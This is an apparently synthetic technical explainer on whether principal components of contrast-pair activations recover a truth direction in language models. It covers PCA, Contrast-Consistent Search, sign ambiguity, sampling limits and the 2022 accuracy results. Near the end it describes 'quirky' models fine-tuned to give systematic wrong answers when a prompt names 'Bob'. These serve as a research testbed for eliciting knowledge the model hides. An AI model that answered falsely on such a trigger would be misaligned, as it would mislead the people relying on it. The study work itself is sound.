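# Rank and variance share of truth among the principal components of contrast-pair activations

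## Contrast pairs, difference vectors and principal components

A contrast pair consists of two texts that give opposite answers to the same question, exactly one of which is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) ran language models on many such pairs and searched the models' internal activity for a pattern that separates true texts from false ones, without using labels for which texts were true. One of their methods was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data varies most. The direction of greatest variance often separated true answers from false ones. How often this happens, and how much of the variance truth accounts for, depends on the model, the questions and how researchers prepare the data.

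Researchers want methods that work without labels because human supervision can leave errors in a model's output. A model trained to imitate human writing can reproduce common misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings can make errors that the raters miss. If the model's internal activity still differs between true and false statements, a method that needs no labels might recover that difference on questions that people cannot check.

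### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation (or hidden state). GPT-J, one of the six models in the 2022 experiments, has 28 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so each activation is a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

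Burns and colleagues took activations from the last token of the text and, by default, the last layer. Using the last token makes sense in models like GPT-J, which process text from left to right, because an activation there can reflect only the text up to its own position, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text.

A direction in activation space is a vector *w* of length one. Multiplying each number in an activation by the matching number in *w* and adding up the products (the dot product) gives a score that measures how far the activation lies along *w*. A linear probe is a classifier that applies a threshold to this score to separate "true" from "false". Researchers usually fit *w* to examples already labeled as true or false. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) points out that using a linear probe assumes that the model represents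 the feature of interest along some direction. Label-free methods rely on the same assumption and differ only in fitting *w* without labels.

### From a question to a difference vector

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" Adding "Yes" to the end gives one text, *x*⁺, and adding "No" gives the other, *x*⁻. Nobody needs to know the correct answer to build this pair. The model then processes the two texts separately, and the researcher records the last-token activation of each at the same layer, φ(*x*⁺) and φ(*x*⁻). The difference vector is

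*d* = φ(*x*⁺) − φ(*x*⁻).

Both texts in a contrast pair contain the same question, so subtracting their activations should cancel much of what the model computes about the question's topic or phrasing. The two answers can be "Yes" and "No", or other labels such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review, where the true text is the one that ends with the correct sentiment.

Two differences remain after subtraction in every pair, because the texts end in different words and only one of them is true. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) treats the difference vector as the sum of a knowledge part and a part for the wording of the answer. If the parts do add up like this, the wording part is the same for every question, while the knowledge part points one way when "Yes" is correct and the opposite way when "No" is correct. Burns and colleagues try to remove the wording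 part by per-answer centring, which subtracts the mean "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the mean "No" activation from every "No" activation.

Other researchers build their pairs from statements. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, pairs "The Sun is a star" with "The Sun is a planet". Whoever writes the statements must know which one is true, so this design needs more supervision than yes-no pairs, which can come from questions that nobody has answered yet.

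Schouten and Bloem describe an ideal case in which the two activations in a pair differ only by some multiple of one vector, which is the same for all questions. All the difference vectors would then lie on a single line. Real difference vectors scatter in many directions, and PCA describes that scatter.

### PCA on a small example

Suppose a model's activations each had only two numbers, and four questions gave the centred difference vectors below. The figures are invented.

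| Question | Difference vector | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| B | (1, 3) | 2.83 | −1.41 |
| C | (−3, −1) | −2.83 | −1.41 |
| D | (−1, −3) | −2.83 | 1.41 |

Each coordinate averages zero, so its variance is the mean of its squares. For the first coordinate this is (9 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 5, and the second coordinate also gives 5. The covariance is the mean of the products of the two coordinates, (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. It is positive because the coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix therefore has top row (5, 3) and bottom row (3, 5).

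An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that stays on the same line when multiplied by the matrix, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. Multiplying the covariance matrix by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so these two vectors are eigenvectors with eigenvalues 8 and 2. Scaled to length one, they are the principal components, and each eigenvalue equals the variance along its component. The total variance is 8 + 2 = 10, which is also the sum of the two original variances. Component 1 therefore explains 80% of the variance and component 2 the other 20%.

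The procedure is the same with more dimensions. PCA first finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all those already found, and repeats this second step until no dimensions remain (Shlens, 2014, *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*).

PCA does not use the correct answers, so the component with the most variance need not be the one that best separates "Yes" questions from "No" questions. In the table, component 1 separates questions A and B from C and D. If the correct answer is "Yes" for A and B and "No" for C and D, component 1 sorts all four questions correctly. If the answer is instead "Yes" for A and D and "No" for B and C, the difference vectors, components and variances stay the same, but component 2 sorts all four correctly and component 1 sorts only two.

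### The top-component classifier

Burns and colleagues turned this into a five-step classifier, the top-principal-component version of Contrastive Representation Clustering (CRC-TPC).

1. Write each question as a contrast pair and record the two last-token activations.
2. Centre the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately.
3. Subtract one from the other to get a difference vector for each question.
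4. Run PCA on the difference vectors and keep the first component.
5. Project every difference vector on that component, and put the questions with scores above zero in one group and those below zero in the other.

If the method works, "Yes" is the correct answer throughout one group and "No" throughout the other. The method assumes that the direction with the highest variance separates the clusters of interest, because a direction that separates two clusters well should have high variance. That reason is plausible, but it is the converse of the assumption, which can still be false.

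Some algebra shows why truth is at least a good candidate. Along any direction, let *a* be the score of the centred "Yes" activation and *b* the score of the centred "No" activation. The variance of the difference is

Var(*a* − *b*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*a*, *b*).

The variance of *a* − *b*, the difference between the scores of a pair's two texts along a direction, is large when the scores are spread out and when *a* tends to be high where *b* is low. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes the top component as a direction of high variance whose value correlates negatively between logically inconsistent statements. A truth direction should behave this way because one text in each pair is true and the other is false.

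### Contrast-Consistent Search

The main method of the 2022 paper, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), builds the logic of the pair directly into a training objective. CCS fits a linear probe whose score passes through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result serves as the probability that a text is true. Writing *p*⁺ for the probability of the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for that of the "No" text, the loss for one pair has two terms:

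consistency loss = (*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = (the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could make this term zero by giving every text a probability of 0.5. The confidence term penalizes that solution, but a probe could make the confidence term zero by giving every text a probability of zero. With *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 for both, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The lowest loss a probe can reach while ignoring its input is 0.2, which it gets by giving 0.4 every time.

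Burns and colleagues trained ten probes from random starting points, minimizing the average loss over all pairs, and kept the probe with the lowest loss. To answer a question, CCS averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". In the example above, these are 0.9 and 0.8, so the average is 0.85.

CCS is more similar to PCA than it appears. Schouten and Bloem trained probes with one or the other loss term removed, using Llama-2-7b's activations for film reviews. They measured how closely the resulting directions matched the leading principal components of the activations themselves, not of the differences. Probes trained on consistency alone hardly overlapped with those components. Probes trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first component (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The confidence term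 evidently pulls CCS towards directions of high variance, as well as ruling out the 0.5 solution.

The consistency term is much less specific to truth than its motivation suggests. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the best possible CCS loss. For any such property, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a probe could give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text a probability of 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. The probe would then be perfectly consistent and confident on every pair. The theorem shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express most of these properties, and training may never arrive at them. But if CCS does find truth, this must be partly because of how the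 model's activations are arranged, since many other features would achieve an equally low loss.

### Which side is true?

Neither method determines which of its two groups is the true one. If a vector is an eigenvector, so is its negative, with the same eigenvalue. Likewise, a CCS probe that is certain about every question has zero loss whether its answers are all right or all wrong. Mallen and colleagues call this the sign ambiguity.

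Vicidomini proves that swapping the "true" and "false" labels within any pair does not change the axis found by singular value decomposition of the raw difference vectors. This method is closely related to PCA but does not subtract the mean. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of a difference vector, but the calculation depends only on the products of the vector's coordinates with one another, which stay the same. Labels are used afterwards to decide which end of the axis means "true" and to score the result.

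In principle, one could determine the sign without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the group it falls into is the false group. Burns and colleagues describe this procedure in an appendix, but for their evaluations they simply scored both ways of labelling the groups on the test set and reported the higher accuracy. Mallen and colleagues flipped the probe if its AUROC on a separate labelled validation set fell below 0.5. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one.) Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, also chose whichever sign gave the higher AUROC.

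Accuracy is computed with the better of two labellings, so it can never fall below 50%, and chance performance is above 50%. For purely random guesses, the effect is small unless the test set is tiny. Such guesses average 69% on four questions and about 52% on 400, the size of most test sets in the 2022 paper.

Random directions in activation space can classify statements much more accurately than chance. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured the accuracy of CCS probes before any training and found an average of 75% on some of the easier datasets. A single direction scores all the questions in a related way, so its accuracy can be much further from 50% than that of independent guesses. If it gets only 25% right, swapping the true and false labels raises this to 75%. In a reply to the post, Burns doubted that random directions would do as well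 for most models and datasets, and noted that moving from 75% to 95% accuracy still removes four-fifths of the errors. Both points are fair, but an accuracy of 70% from a label-free method is hard to interpret without knowing what an untrained probe scores on the same data. Farquhar, Mallen, Canavan and their colleagues all include random probes as a baseline.

### Why variance might single out truth

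A label-free method can find truth only if some property distinguishes truth from the other features in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues proved that logical consistency alone cannot do this. The simplest remaining candidate is high variance. If truth is the main difference between the two members of a pair, it should account for the most variance in the difference vectors, and PCA should find it first.

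According to Shlens, PCA assumes that large variances carry the signal of interest. This is reasonable in Shlens's example of cameras recording a ball on a spring, because the ball moves along one line and the remaining variance is measurement noise. A language model's activations contain many features besides truth, and some of them may also differ between the members of a pair.

The rank of truth among the components also determines how much extra information a user would need to identify it. Burns has suggested, in a passage that Roger quotes, that a model may have so few truth-like features that a few more bits would identify its beliefs. If truth were always among the first five components, there would be ten candidates, counting both signs, and a handful of labelled questions could probably pick out the right one. The search would need far more labels if truth could be anywhere among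 several hundred components, and PCA would then lose most of its appeal as a label-free method.

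## What rank and variance share measure, and what they do not

Researchers measure where truth falls among the principal components in several ways, and the results can disagree. For example, a direction can account for little of the variance and still classify true and false statements almost perfectly.

### Four measures

Let *v*₁, *v*₂, … be the principal components of the difference vectors, and λ₁, λ₂, … the variances along them. Let *t* be a unit-length truth direction estimated separately, usually with labels.

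The rank of truth is the number of the component with the largest absolute cosine to *t*. A rank of 1 means that no other component is closer to *t* than the first, but the first may not be close to *t*.

One can also look for the single component that classifies best, without using *t*. Schouten and Bloem give the accuracy of each of the first five components on nine datasets. Choosing the best component requires labels, and choosing from many candidates inflates the result. Centring makes the difference vectors sum to zero, so 600 pairs yield at most 599 components. If all 599 gave random answers to 400 test questions, the best would still score about 58%.

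Schouten and Bloem use another measure to compare CCS probes with the components of the activations. They compute the fraction of the length of a probe's direction θ that lies in the first *K* components. To do this, they take the dot product of θ with each of those components, sum the squares, take the square root, and divide by the length of θ. A value of 1 means θ lies entirely within the first *K* components. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.05 for *K* = 10.

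The variance share does not refer to individual components at all. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the difference vectors, the variance along *t* is *t*ᵀΣ*t*, and the total variance is tr Σ, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The variance share is

*t*ᵀΣ*t* / tr Σ.

The four-question example from the previous section shows how these measures differ. Suppose the correct answer is "Yes" for A and B and "No" for C and D, and a labelled probe has found the direction *t* = (1, 0). The scores along *t* are 3, 1, −3 and −1, so *t* sorts all four questions correctly.

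| Measure | Result for *t* = (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| Rank of truth | Undefined: the cosine is 0.71 with both components |
| Best-classifying component | Component 1 (four of four correct, against two of four) |
| Fraction of *t* in the first *K* components | 0.71 for *K* = 1, and 1 for *K* = 2 |
| Variance share | 5/10 = 50% |

Rank and variance share are connected because the variance along *t* is an average of the components' variances, weighted by the squared cosines: *t*ᵀΣ*t* = λ₁cos²(*t*, *v*₁) + λ₂cos²(*t*, *v*₂) + … In the example this is 8/2 + 2/2 = 5. Truth's variance share can therefore never exceed that of the first component. A share above 50% also guarantees a rank of 1, though a share below 50% does not. If the squared cosine with *v*₁ were one half or less, the variance along *t* could be at most the average of λ₁ and λ₂, which is no more than half the total.

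### A model with one signal

A simple model shows what determines each measure. Write each difference vector as

*d* = *y* *a* *t* + *e*,

where *y* is +1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is correct. The number *a* sets the size of the signal, and *e* is everything else that differs between the two texts. Assume that *e* averages zero and is unrelated to *y*, and that each answer is correct equally often (unbalanced labels would shrink the signal's variance). The covariance matrix is then

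Σ = *a*² *t**t*ᵀ + *C*,

where *C* is the covariance matrix of *e*. If σ² is the noise variance along *t*, the total variance along *t* is *a*² + σ². For noise that follows a bell curve, splitting the scores along *t* at zero gives an accuracy of Φ(*a*/σ), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

Accuracy therefore depends on the ratio of signal to noise along *t*, while variance share depends on their sum relative to the variance in all other directions. Suppose the total variance is 100, *a* = 3 and σ² = 1. The variance along *t* is 9 + 1 = 10, so truth has a 10% share. A competing feature, unrelated to truth and perpendicular to *t*, has a variance of 20, and the remaining 70 is spread thinly over thousands of other directions. The competing feature becomes component 1 and truth becomes component 2. Classifying along *t* gives Φ(3), or 99.9% accuracy,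 but the top-component classifier uses the competing feature and scores 50%.

More noise along *t* makes truth rank higher, even though it makes classification worse. In the table, only σ² varies, while the signal and the other directions stay fixed.

| Noise variance along *t* | Variance along *t* | Variance share | Rank of truth | Accuracy along *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.0% | 2 | 99.9% |
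| 9 | 18 | 16.7% | 2 | 84.1% |
| 16 | 25 | 21.7% | 1 | 77.3% |

Truth can also rank first with a tiny share of the variance. If the noise variance is 1 in each of 4,096 directions and *a*² = 3, the variance is 4 along *t* and 1 in every other direction. Truth is then component 1, which has 96% accuracy but only 0.1% of the total variance.

"The truth direction" can mean two things. Schouten and Bloem distinguish the direction along which an activation must move to change from true to false from the direction that best separates true texts from false ones. In the model, *t* is the direction of movement, and the best linear classifier is proportional to *C*⁻¹*t*. They coincide if the noise along *t* is uncorrelated with the noise in other directions. Suppose instead that *a* = 1, and that the noise has variance 1 along both *t* and a perpendicular direction, with a correlation of 0.8 between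 them. The best classifier then lies 39 degrees from *t*, because it uses the second direction to cancel some of the noise in the first. Its accuracy is 95%, compared with 84% for *t*, but the variance along it is 0.83, compared with 2 along *t*. Two researchers could therefore correctly estimate truth directions from the same data and report different ranks.

### When truth is split over several components

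PCA can separate two features only if their variances differ. Suppose truth and another feature both have a variance of 10, along perpendicular directions *t* and *u*. If they are exactly uncorrelated, every direction in the plane of *t* and *u* has the same variance, so any perpendicular pair in that plane can serve as components. If their covariance is 0.1, the components are the two diagonals between *t* and *u*, with variances of 10.1 and 9.9, and each has a cosine of 0.71 with *t*. With the signal and noise from the first row above, each diagonal would classify about 82% of questions correctly, although *t* lies in the same plane and classifies 99.9% correctly. If the variances were 10 and 11 instead, the same covariance would turn the components only about 6 degrees away from *t* and *u*.

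Sampling creates such covariances even between unrelated features. Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, studied this problem in climate data, where "empirical orthogonal functions" is the usual name for principal components. For two components whose variances have the ratio γ (smaller over larger), the typical angle by which *n* independent samples mix them is

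√γ / ((1 − γ)√*n*) radians.

With 600 pairs, the competing feature and truth in the worked example (variances of 20 and 10) would mix by only about 3 degrees. With variances of 20 and 18, they would mix by about 22 degrees. Quadrelli and colleagues also discuss a common rule from North and colleagues, which treats two components as separate only if the gap between their variances exceeds the sum of their sampling errors. Under this rule, with 600 pairs, the smaller variance must be below about 89% of the larger.

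The plane spanned by two mixed components can be stable even when the components are not. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, bound the error for a whole block of neighbouring components using the gaps between the block and the components outside it, not the gaps within it. If truth is split between components 2 and 3, its rank may change from one sample to the next while the fraction of *t* in the first three components hardly changes. That fraction is therefore a safer measure than rank when neighbouring variances are close.

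In Schouten and Bloem's results on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, principal components 1 and 3 each classify 77% of the examples correctly when the activations come from the answer token. The best of 30 CCS probes reaches 90%. A truth direction split across these two components would produce this pattern, but so could two separate features that each correlate with the correct answer.

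### How many pairs PCA needs

PCA finds directions of high variance even in pure noise, because some directions vary more than others in any finite sample. A real signal must exceed this chance variation before PCA can detect it. Let *p* be the number of dimensions and *n* the number of pairs, and suppose the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction. When *p* and *n* are both large, the first component has some relation to *t* only if

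*a*²/σ² > √(*p*/*n*).

In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2008) proved that the behaviour of the largest sample variance changes at this threshold. Their proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions, and they conjectured that the same threshold holds for real data. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) covers real data that need not be Gaussian, even when there are more dimensions than samples.

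That case applies to Burns and colleagues, who used 1,000 questions from most datasets and put 60% of them in the training set, giving 600 pairs per prompt. For GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, √(4,096/600) is about 2.6, so the signal's variance must be about 2.6 times the per-coordinate noise variance to reach the threshold. COPA, a dataset of 500 questions about causes and effects, has only 300 training pairs per prompt, which raises the factor to 3.7. Using several prompts for each question adds difference vectors but not independent questions, so it lowers the threshold by less than the larger count suggests.

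How close the first component comes to *t* above the threshold follows from a formula in Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*. Nadler's model is the one-signal model above with equal Gaussian noise in every direction. Writing *s* for *a*²/σ², the squared cosine between the first component and *t* is

(*s*²*n*/*p* − 1) / (*s*²*n*/*p* + *s*),

and below the threshold it is zero. The table applies this to 600 pairs in 4,096 dimensions.

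| Signal variance ÷ noise variance | Accuracy along *t* | Cosine of component 1 with *t* | Accuracy of component 1 on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 96% | 0.27 | 68% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.46 | 82% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 0.72 | 98% |

A direction that separates true from false with 92% accuracy can thus be undetectable by PCA. If the top-component classifier fails, the model may still represent truth along a direction that 600 pairs are too few to reveal. However, with equal noise in 4,096 directions, a signal at the detection threshold contributes only 0.06% of the total variance.

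Sampling also inflates the variance of the leading components. In pure noise with 600 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, the sample variance along the first component is about 13 times the true variance of each coordinate. Baik and Silverstein simulated 1,000 samples in 2,000 dimensions, with a true variance of 4 in one direction, 3 in another, 0.1 in a third and 1 in the rest. Their theory predicts that the two largest sample variances will be 6.67 and 6, and the simulation with Gaussian data gave 6.40 and 5.85. The variance of the first component on its own training data therefore overstates how much the data vary in that direction. A researcher can avoid this bias by measuring the variance along the component on new pairs.

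These formulas describe the limit of large samples and dimensions. Nadler shows that finite data have no sharp threshold, but the first component can still suddenly lose its relation to the signal when the largest noise variance exceeds the signal's. Real activations also violate the assumption of equal noise, since a few directions carry much more variance than the rest. The factor of 2.6 is best treated as the requirement in a favourable case, with no strong competing features. In the worked example, truth is far above the threshold because the noise in most directions is tiny, yet truth still ranks second.

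### Can a network rescale truth?

Burns and colleagues raise a more basic objection to using variance at all. They argue that variance is not intrinsic to a network's behaviour, because stretching a direction in activation space leaves the behaviour unchanged if later layers compensate.

The argument is easy to confirm in a purely linear setting, where the next step multiplies an activation *h* by a weight matrix *W*. If we replace *h* with *Sh*, where *S* doubles lengths along *t* and leaves other directions unchanged, and replace *W* with *WS*⁻¹, the network's outputs stay the same because *WS*⁻¹*Sh* = *Wh*. In the worked example, the variance along *t* rises from 10 to 40 and the total from 100 to 130, so truth now has a 31% share and becomes component 1. The accuracy along *t* stays at 99.9%, because the signal and the noise have both doubled, but the top-component classifier's accuracy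 rises from 50% to 99.9%.

Whether this is possible in a real transformer depends on where the researcher records the activations. Inside an attention head, the network multiplies its input by one set of weights to get "values", averages the values over tokens, and multiplies the average by a second set, the output weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that scaling the value weights by *c* and the output weights by 1/*c* leaves the head's contribution unchanged. A single factor stretches all the head's directions equally, so it would not alter ranks within the head. But no nonlinear step separates the two sets of weights, so the same algebra works for any invertible matrix. That includes a matrix that stretches a single direction, so the objection is correct for these activations.

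Truth probes more often use the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Many transformers normalize this total at the start of each layer. The simplest version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by a measure of its length. If *S* stretches one direction, the normalization divides by the length of *Sx* rather than *x*. Later weights can undo *S* but not the change in length, because that change varies between texts unless *S* is a rotation or reflection, a uniform scaling, or a combination of these.

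*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes this symmetry of the residual stream, a positive scale factor times an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), shared by all layers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that models using LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of each activation's coordinates, can be rewritten in the same form. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling the activations doesn't change rank or variance share, because the components rotate or reflect with the activations and uniform scaling multiplies every variance by the same factor.

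So the objection nearly holds in the residual stream for directions that make up little of an activation, but it does not hold exactly. If *t* accounts for 0.1% of an activation's squared length, doubling *t* changes the activation's length by only 0.15%, and the compensated network would behave almost as before.

The objection also applies to activations recorded after a normalization layer has applied its learned scale factors. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the next layer's weights can absorb these factors, so one can change the factors freely and adjust those weights to compensate. Whether the objection applies to the last layer's activations therefore depends on whether the software records them before or after the final normalization.

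### Measures that do not depend on scale

Burns and colleagues responded to their own objection with a second clustering method, bimodal salience search. It looks for a direction along which the difference vectors form two tight groups, however far apart those groups are. If *z* is the score of a difference vector along a direction, the method minimizes

(Var(*z* given *z* < 0) + Var(*z* given *z* ≥ 0)) / Var(*z*).

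Doubling every score multiplies the top and bottom of this bimodality ratio by four, so the ratio does not change. In the worked example, the two groups along *t* each have a variance of about 1 and the total is 10, which gives a ratio of 0.2. If the competing feature follows a bell curve, its ratio is 0.73, whatever its variance. The search would therefore favor truth, whereas PCA favors the competing feature. The search would lose this advantage if the competing feature also took two distinct values. The advantage is also small when the signal is weak. If *a* = σ, the ratio along *t* is 0.64, only slightly below the bell curve's 0.73.

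There is no closed formula for the direction with the lowest bimodality ratio, so Burns and colleagues start from 20 random directions, improve each by gradient descent and keep the best. Averaged over five models, this method classified 70.2% of examples correctly and the top-component classifier 70.1%, so removing the dependence on scale made almost no difference. It did matter for T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets and is not included in the average. T0's accuracy was 79.0% with the bimodality ratio and 65.3% with the top component.

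Schouten and Bloem take a different approach, comparing the variance of the difference with the variance of the original activations. As before, let *a* and *b* be the scores of the centred "Yes" and "No" activations along a direction *w* (this *a* is a score, not the signal size). Their difference-relative contrast is

Var(*a* − *b*) − Var(*a*) − Var(*b*) = −2 Cov(*a*, *b*),

and their ratio-relative contrast is

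Var(*a* − *b*) / (Var(*a*) + Var(*b*)).

The ratio is 0 if the two scores are always equal, 1 if they are uncorrelated, and 2 if they are always exact opposites. Both versions are eigenproblems, so a standard matrix calculation finds the directions in order, from best to worst, without random starting points. The ratio version solves *D*ᵀ*Dw* = ω*X*ᵀ*Xw*, where the rows of *D* are the difference vectors, the rows of *X* are all the individual activations, and ω is the ratio.

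Suppose the competing feature in the worked example is the question's topic, which subtraction removes only in part. If its scores have a variance of 100 in each text and a covariance of 90, their difference has a variance of 100 + 100 − 180 = 20, and the ratio is 20/200 = 0.1. If the truth scores have a variance of 2.75 in each text and a covariance of −2.25, their difference has a variance of 10, and the ratio is 10/5.5 = 1.8. Truth has the higher ratio, although the topic has twice as much variance in the differences. Any other feature that reversed within each pair would also have a ratio close to 2.

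The ratio is unaffected by any invertible linear change of the activations, not only by rescaling a single direction. If every activation *x* is replaced by *Ax*, where *A* is an invertible matrix, the score of *Ax* along *w* equals the score of *x* along *A*ᵀ*w*. Each direction in the new space therefore has a counterpart in the old space with the same scores and the same ratio. The eigenvalues and the resulting classifications also stay the same. The difference-relative version lacks this property, because stretching a direction multiplies the covariance along it. Like PCA, it keeps its ranking only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

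Schouten and Bloem tried maximizing the relative variance of *a* − *b* and minimizing that of *a* + *b*, hoping that one would find the direction of movement and the other the best classifier. Both problems have the same solutions, because the variances of *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* always add up to 2(Var(*a*) + Var(*b*)), and a direction that maximizes one ratio therefore minimizes the other.

Scale-free measures have a serious weakness when there are more dimensions than pairs. With 600 pairs from one prompt in 4,096 dimensions, the activations are normally linearly independent apart from the constraint that centring imposes. For almost any way of sorting the questions into two groups, some direction then gives every question in a group the same score and the two texts in each pair opposite scores. Such a direction has a perfect bimodality ratio of 0 and a perfect contrast ratio of 2, even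 if the groups have nothing to do with truth. PCA avoids this because those directions usually have very little variance.

Wu, Sun and Yang (2025), in *PCA++*, found a similar instability in a closely related eigenproblem, designed for pairs whose members share a signal and differ in background. In their simulations, the error rose sharply as the number of dimensions grew relative to the number of samples. Keeping only the leading components of the covariance matrix in the constraint made the method stable again. For truth probes, this remedy brings back the dependence on scale, because it restricts the search to the directions of highest variance.

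## How often the first component tracks truth

### The argument for a high rank

The reasoning behind the top-component classifier has four steps.

1. The two texts in a contrast pair differ mainly in their answer word and in whether they are true.
2. Per-answer centring removes the effect of the answer word.
3. Truth therefore produces more of the remaining variance than anything else does.
4. PCA finds the direction of greatest variance, so the first component separates true from false.

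The argument also works only if the model represents truth. Burns and colleagues point out that this requires the model to be able to judge whether a text is true and to actually do so while processing it. They do not know exactly when both conditions hold.

The claim that the two texts differ in little else is most plausible when the answers are single words. In PIQA, a dataset about physical common sense, each answer is a complete sentence, and in COPA it is usually a short one. Two such sentences differ in content as well as in truth, and the difference in content changes from question to question. Centring subtracts the same vector from every text with a given answer, so it cannot remove this difference. Even a one-word answer may affect the activations more in some questions than in others, and centring does not remove that variation either. Label balance also matters, and according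 to *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, all the 2022 training sets were balanced.

Truth can rank first with a small share of the variance, so the third step does not require the other differences to be small in total. With enough pairs, truth still ranks first despite thousands of small leftover differences, as long as they point in different directions.

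When the first component classifies badly, a supervised probe helps explain why. If the probe also does badly, the model may not represent the answers along any direction. If the probe does well, truth is present, but either something else varies more or there are too few pairs for PCA to find it.

### What the first component maximizes

PCA makes no explicit use of the fact that one text in each pair must be true and the other false, so its success could look like luck. In *VINC-S* (2024), Belrose, Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI, an AI research group, argue that the method is better motivated than it seems. As before, let *a* and *b* be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" activations along a direction. Writing E for the average over questions and expanding the variance gives

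Var(*a* − *b*) = E[*a*²] + E[*b*²] − 2E[*ab*] − (E[*a*] − E[*b*])².

The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The third is positive when the two scores tend to have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. The last is zero after per-answer centring, because both averages are then zero.

A small rearrangement brings out the similarity to CCS. For centred scores,

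Var(*a* − *b*) = 2(E[*a*²] + E[*b*²]) − E[(*a* + *b*)²].

If a CCS probe has no constant term, its two probabilities sum to one exactly when *a* + *b* = 0. The first component therefore maximizes a reward for confident scores minus a penalty for inconsistent ones.

However, enough confidence can outweigh inconsistency. Suppose the scores along a truth direction have a variance of 2.5 in each text and are always exact opposites. Their difference has a variance of 2.5 + 2.5 + 5 = 10. Along another direction, the scores have a variance of 6 in each text and no correlation, so their difference has a variance of 12. PCA picks the second direction, although it is not consistent. EleutherAI's heading for this argument, that PCA on contrast pairs "implies negation-consistency", is therefore too strong.

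The group also gave the variance and consistency terms separate weights to test how much each contributes. The tests covered twelve tasks, using models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer truthfully when it contained "Alice". The group trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on harder questions in Bob's. In one of two prompt formats, equal weights (the ordinary top component) gave an AUROC of 0.611, averaged over all layers. The best settings all kept the variance term and dropped the consistency term, and reached 0.648. EleutherAI describes all the effects as small, and the contrast pairs ended at a different token from the fine-tuning texts. Still, the results don't support the idea that PCA works because it enforces consistency.

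### The 2022 accuracies

The largest test of the top component is still the original one, in which Burns and colleagues used six models released between 2019 and 2021. RoBERTa and DeBERTa process the whole text at once, GPT-J processes it from left to right, and T5, UnifiedQA and T0 use an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output. The ten datasets cover review sentiment, article topics, inference between sentences, story endings, cause and effect, reading comprehension and physical common sense. Each dataset had equal numbers of questions for the two answers, and Burns and colleagues phrased every question in about nine ways.

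| Model | Top component | CCS | Supervised probe | Share of the supervised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 65.7% | 62.1% | 79.8% | 53% |
| DeBERTa | 77.0% | 78.5% | 86.1% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 60.8% | 61.7% | 78.1% | 38% |
| T5 | 68.3% | 71.5% | 84.6% | 53% |
| UnifiedQA | 78.8% | 82.1% | 89.8% | 72% |
| Mean of these five | 70.1% | 71.2% | 83.7% | 60% |
| T0 | 65.3% | 77.6% | 90.5% | 38% |

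The last column divides the first component's accuracy above 50% by that of the supervised probe, which is trained on labels. The average ratio is 60%. The first component is also slightly more accurate on average than the models' own answers, which were right 67.2% of the time after Burns and colleagues adjusted them so that each answer came up equally often.

The first component often carries information about truth, but it usually falls well short of the best linear classifier. The gap is 17 points for GPT-J, the only one of the six models with the decoder-only design that most later language models share. The comparison slightly favors the supervised probe, a logistic regression, because it receives both activations of each pair and can weight them separately.

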